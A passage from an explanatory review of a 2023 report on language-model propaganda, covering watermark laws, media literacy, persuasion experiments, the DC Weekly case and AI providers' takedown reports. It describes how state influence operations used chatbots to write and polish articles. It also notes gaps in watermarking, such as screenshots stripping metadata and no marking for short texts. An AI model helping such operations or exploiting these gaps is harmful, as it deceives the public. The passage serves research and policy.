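The standard is now more widely used for images. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta use it, and OpenAI also adds a watermark in the pixels because metadata is easy to lose. Anthropic attaches signed records to the image files Claude produces, but a screenshot is enough to remove them.

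Laws on marking have arrived at the same time:

| Date | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of new systems must make generated text, images, audio and video machine-detectable |
| Start of August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed data in AI-generated images and audio |
| 30 September 2026 | California's SB 1000 | The Act extends to smaller providers |
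| 2 December 2026 | End of the EU's transition period | Systems already on the market before August must comply too |
| 2 February 2027 | EU code of practice | Signatories' watermark detection must be interoperable |

California's embedding duty, described in Maxwell (2026), *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, concerns images and audio, so the EU's rules matter more for written propaganda. The EU duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. In practice, the voluntary code normally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. For free-form text it calls for only a watermark, and only in texts longer than 200 tokens, which excludes most social media posts.

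The code also lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts while results remain unreliable. This protects people from false accusations but leaves readers unable to check text themselves. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools.

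According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a separate EU duty to tell readers about AI text generally covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Covert propagandists would presumably ignore this duty. The duty on providers is more promising because it doesn't depend on propagandists' honesty.

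### Media literacy and tools for readers

The last two measures try to make propaganda less effective once people see it. The report cites some evidence that media literacy training works. In one cited study, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people short tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in a national US sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. The tips had no effect in a largely rural area of northern India, so a campaign that works on one audience may fail on another.

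Some of what media literacy campaigns teach is outdated. They often tell people to look for repeated phrases or accounts with no personal posts, mistakes that a language model easily avoids. The authors thought it better to teach people to check claims and recognise slanted writing, which is useful whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Even that may not help against an operation that merely crowds out real news.

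The report also raises the concern that warnings about bots would teach people to dismiss anyone they disagreed with as fake. Later experiments support a broader version of this concern. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. Surveys can't show how long such scepticism lasts, but judging a campaign only by the falsehoods people reject will overstate its benefits.

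Labels on AI text could have a similar side effect. In an experiment the report cites, people trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles equally whether they were told that all the profiles were AI-written or that all were human-written. When told that the profiles were a mixture, they distrusted the ones they thought were AI-written. Current watermarks would allow only partial labelling, which resembles the mixed case.

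Developers could instead give readers AI tools. The report describes browser extensions that flag suspected fake accounts, search tools that put a claim in context, and models that identify flaws in an argument. According to the report, these tools would probably inherit social biases, and readers may choose ones that confirm what they already believe. Platforms may block outside tools to protect privacy or keep users engaged, and may offer weaker ones themselves to avoid regulation.

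So far, the providers' public tools mostly check files. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker to look for a signed record from Claude, and OpenAI has public tools for images and audio from its models. For text, readers have commercial detectors such as Pangram, which look for typical AI phrasing because they lack the providers' keys. OpenAI withdrew its own similar detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Tools that check a claim against other sources don't depend on detecting AI text, so they work equally well on text from open-weight models. But they can do little about statements that are true but misleading, and they help only readers who stop to use them.

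## How the report was received and what later evidence shows

### First reactions

Early coverage often presented the report's options as recommendations. In Platformer's *Can 'radioactive data' save the internet from AI's influence?*, the technology journalist Casey Newton described two "proposed solutions". Newton thought it straightforward and necessary for platforms to check suspicious posts against AI providers' records, but spreading radioactive data across the web seemed "bonkers" by comparison. Although the article quoted the authors' ethical and technical doubts about radioactive data, its subtitle called it "one solution".

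CyberScoop likewise said the authors urged companies and policymakers to build guardrails. Goldstein was more guarded in an interview with VentureBeat, saying that a measure isn't worth adopting just because it is possible, and that potential adopters should first assess whether it is desirable.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT* wrongly said that the paper did not evaluate individual measures, although the paper discusses each one under four criteria. The article was more useful on OpenAI's motives. It pointed out that the company had to deal with misuse partly to protect its business, because governments might otherwise regulate it harshly.

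Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two partner institutes praised the report's balance and its cost analysis, which helped show where intervention would matter most. Three of them had attended the 2021 workshop, so they were not entirely independent. Their main criticism was that the report explained how language models make propaganda cheaper but said little about how the same models could make it more expensive. Defenders might use the models to detect misleading content, give readers context on claims, or improve ranking systems that reward less divisive posts.

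The criticism seems fair, though the report lists AI tools for readers among its fourteen measures. Defenders have since found uses for AI that the report hardly discussed. OpenAI says in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its own AI tools cut investigations from weeks or months to days.

### The case that the threat was overstated

A more basic objection was that lowering the cost of producing text would make little difference. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in March 2023, days after the LLaMA leak, in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They recommended the report as a good overview of hypothetical misuse, "emphasis on hypothetical", but did not go through its arguments.

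They argued that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years, yet nobody had documented a malicious campaign that used one. They doubted that such campaigns had gone unnoticed, because plenty of other misuse had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and bots flooding a science fiction magazine with submissions. They thought something other than the cost of producing lies held propagandists back. Similarly, spammers find it harder to reach the few people who will fall for a scam than to write the email.

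Narayanan and Kapoor took no position in the article on whether developers should publish model weights, but said that a lower risk of misuse would be an argument for doing so. They also warned that companies with proprietary models have an interest in exaggerating the danger.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, developed the objection in more detail. They cite Goldstein's persuasion experiment but not the report, and they discuss misinformation in general. Their argument has three parts:

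- **Quantity.** Misinformation is already plentiful and free, yet most people see very little of it. A small, active group consumes most of it, and these people seek it out because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. More supply won't create more demand or more attention.
- **Quality.** Propagandists could already make their material look more reliable if they wanted to. AI can also improve real journalism, which people read far more. To tip the balance, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news.
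- **Personalisation.** AI doesn't make it cheaper to reach a chosen person, and tailored political messages have had small effects that depend heavily on context.

Simon and his co-authors set aside chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, because in 2023 this was speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models. Simon's team also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media.

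Goldstein and Musser, who co-wrote the report, had conceded part of this. Goldstein warned against "threat inflation", and Musser's cost model covers only writing. Goldstein and colleagues also reply directly to the argument about costs in their paper on the GPT-3 experiment. They suggest that propagandists who save money on writing could spend it on distribution, such as fake accounts and convincing news sites. Cheaper text could then help even if reaching people is the main difficulty.

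The argument about demand applies well to a website that only committed partisans visit, but less well to a covert operation that gets its story into a newspaper, because the newspaper's readers never went looking for propaganda.

### What people believe after reading AI propaganda

The GPT-3 experiment measured the effect of propaganda on people who read it. The researchers took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other topics as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic.

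In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and then said whether they agreed with the main claim, for instance that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. They also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading articles on them, and these ratings served as the comparison.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
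|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two of the 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

Unselected GPT-3 articles thus had 83% of the original propaganda's effect. With a little human work, the figures were 45.6% and 46.4%, which do not differ significantly from the original propaganda's 47.4%. The 52.7% figure probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers used the survey results to choose the best articles, while a propagandist would have to guess which ones would work.

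The original articles were not a high standard to match, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4% thought they were well written. The survey also measured agreement among people who had read an article at the researchers' request, so it does not address the sceptics' point about attention.

The experiments on conversation from 2025 and 2026 have the same limit, though they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that models are strongest in dialogue. Persuasion is harder to find outside the laboratory. CyberScoop discussed the report alongside a study, published the same week, of people who had seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. People wrote those posts, so the result is limited evidence about AI, but it shows that a large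 operation can have no measurable effect.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

As a test of their own argument, Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use over the next few months. A clear case appeared in December 2023, when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly, a supposed American news site with invented journalists, as part of a Russian influence operation.

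*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. After that date, the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories elsewhere. Some articles accidentally included the model's notes. One listed OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author, and another contained an explanation that its tone favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance.

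This is close to what the 2023 report predicted for fronts such as the Inside Syria Media Center, whose plagiarism had exposed it. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months. Wack and colleagues chose those months as the baseline because publication had slowed just before the switch, and using the slower weeks would have exaggerated the gain. They can't rule out other changes, such as more staff or money.

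The site also began to draw on mainstream American news and translated Russian state media, since AI could add the slant that the source lacked. Wack and colleagues report that topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45 on their index. But that index averages the mix of topics within each article, so the wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole covered a broader range of topics.

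To test whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten written before the switch and ten written after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older set did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods.

The case supports the report's claims about cost and volume, but it doesn't show that AI brought the site a larger audience. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted and think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real. Goldstein and his co-authors expected cheap text to help with distribution in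 roughly this way. After the site was exposed, its operators quickly set up similar sites under other names.

### What AI providers have caught

None of the first influence operations that OpenAI described in detail attracted a substantial audience. Its May 2024 report covers five that it had disrupted in three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. All five used OpenAI's models to produce more text with fewer language errors than their staff could have managed alone, and mixed that text with human writing and copied memes. Some operators posted the models' refusal messages by mistake.

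OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, developed at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads, not how many people it convinces. In 2026 the ratings varied much more:

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Main use of OpenAI's models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations | Comments, articles, translation and code | None above 2 |
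| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon", probably from China | Comments and images blaming data centres for electricity prices | No meaningful spread found |
| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs", probably from China | Comments and images attacking US tariffs | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, very probably from Russia | Social media posts promoting a supposed expert institute | Low 3 |
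| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", from Russia | Internal reports to superiors | 5 |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Articles for news sites | 4 |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Social media comments | 2 |

The Iranian operation offers the most useful comparison because the same people used ChatGPT for both comments and articles. The comments drew few likes or replies, but the articles did much better. The operators invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish long articles about the US–Iran conflict and pitched them to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that around a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, and that one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers.

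Distribution was decisive, as the sceptics would expect, but the quality of the writing seems to have helped the operators get it. Darren Linvill, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI made the articles' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. His account counts against the claim that better text adds little, though nobody knows how many readers the articles persuaded.

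OpenAI gave the Russian operation its highest rating to date, but AI-written propaganda contributed little to that rating. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

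According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly saw these operators writing reports for their superiors. They also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts, some of which circulated online. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI concluded that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Among the 30 operations it had exposed by then, those that got material into real media tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

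Chatbots may soon give propagandists another way to reach people. On 20 October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a candidate may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. If such cases become common, the cost of reaching people could fall as well as the cost of writing, and the argument that AI leaves distribution unchanged would be much weaker. The report's measures for dissemination cover posts, public comments and the origin of files, but not what chatbots tell their users.

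### What takedown reports leave out

A provider sees only what people do with its own models. For example, OpenAI could read the posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, but its models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Many of those articles were not written by AI, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2024 that it doesn't always know how people distribute what its models produce.

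Operators can move between models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had caught a year earlier. The companies made that connection because both had published their findings, but neither would see an operator who switched to an open-weight model.

The Chinese company GoLaxy is an example of what American AI providers may be missing. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents suggest the company was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects GoLaxy's public AI platform to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose use no American provider's monitoring would cover. However, the leaked documents may describe what GoLaxy hopes to sell rather than what it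 has achieved.

The operations that providers catch may also be unusual, because careless operators are easier to find. Linvill thought the Russians' habit of having ChatGPT write up their work helped to expose them. If skilled operators escape detection more often, the published cases make AI propaganda look less effective than it is.

Selection by the companies can have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones the company has found. They include nine influence operations, according to the radio station WDBO. Anthropic says it may see an operation while its creators are still building it. Banning its creators at that stage could prevent harm, but then nobody can learn how far the operation would have spread.

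Some of the impact ratings also rest on weak evidence. The operators behind "Dark Clark" took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to look for outside confirmation. In October 2024, OpenAI rated an earlier operation, "Stop News", a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI (2025) looked again the next year, the main X account of the operation's "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets.

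OpenAI also sometimes has a stake in what it reports. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that criticised the data centres OpenAI depends on. It says the accounts exploited existing public concerns and had no meaningful reach, but a reader might still conclude that opposition to data centres is foreign propaganda.

Narayanan and Kapoor called in 2023 for providers to audit how people use and abuse their models, and for platforms to study how common AI-written misinformation is. Case reports don't provide that information. A count of 30 operations over two and a half years can't show whether AI propaganda is becoming more common, because the count also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish.

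DiResta, who co-wrote the report, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats the main question, whether those campaigns influence public opinion, as open. The article's examples also show that propagandists now use AI for much more than writing posts. Iranian state propagandists, for instance, used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

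Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps, as the Clemson team did with DC Weekly. The 2023 report also called for companies, governments and civil society to work together. Stanford, one of the three institutions behind the report, has since lost much of its role in this work. In 2024, after lawsuits and congressional inquiries, it let the contracts of several Internet Observatory staff lapse, including DiResta's. The university denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said the work would continue under new leadership. By October 2025 DiResta was at Georgetown University (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025, *The GoLaxy Revelations*). The US government was also cutting back its efforts to debunk influence campaigns and warn the public about them, according to Axios. These changes leave the public more dependent on AI companies' own accounts of how propagandists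 use their products.
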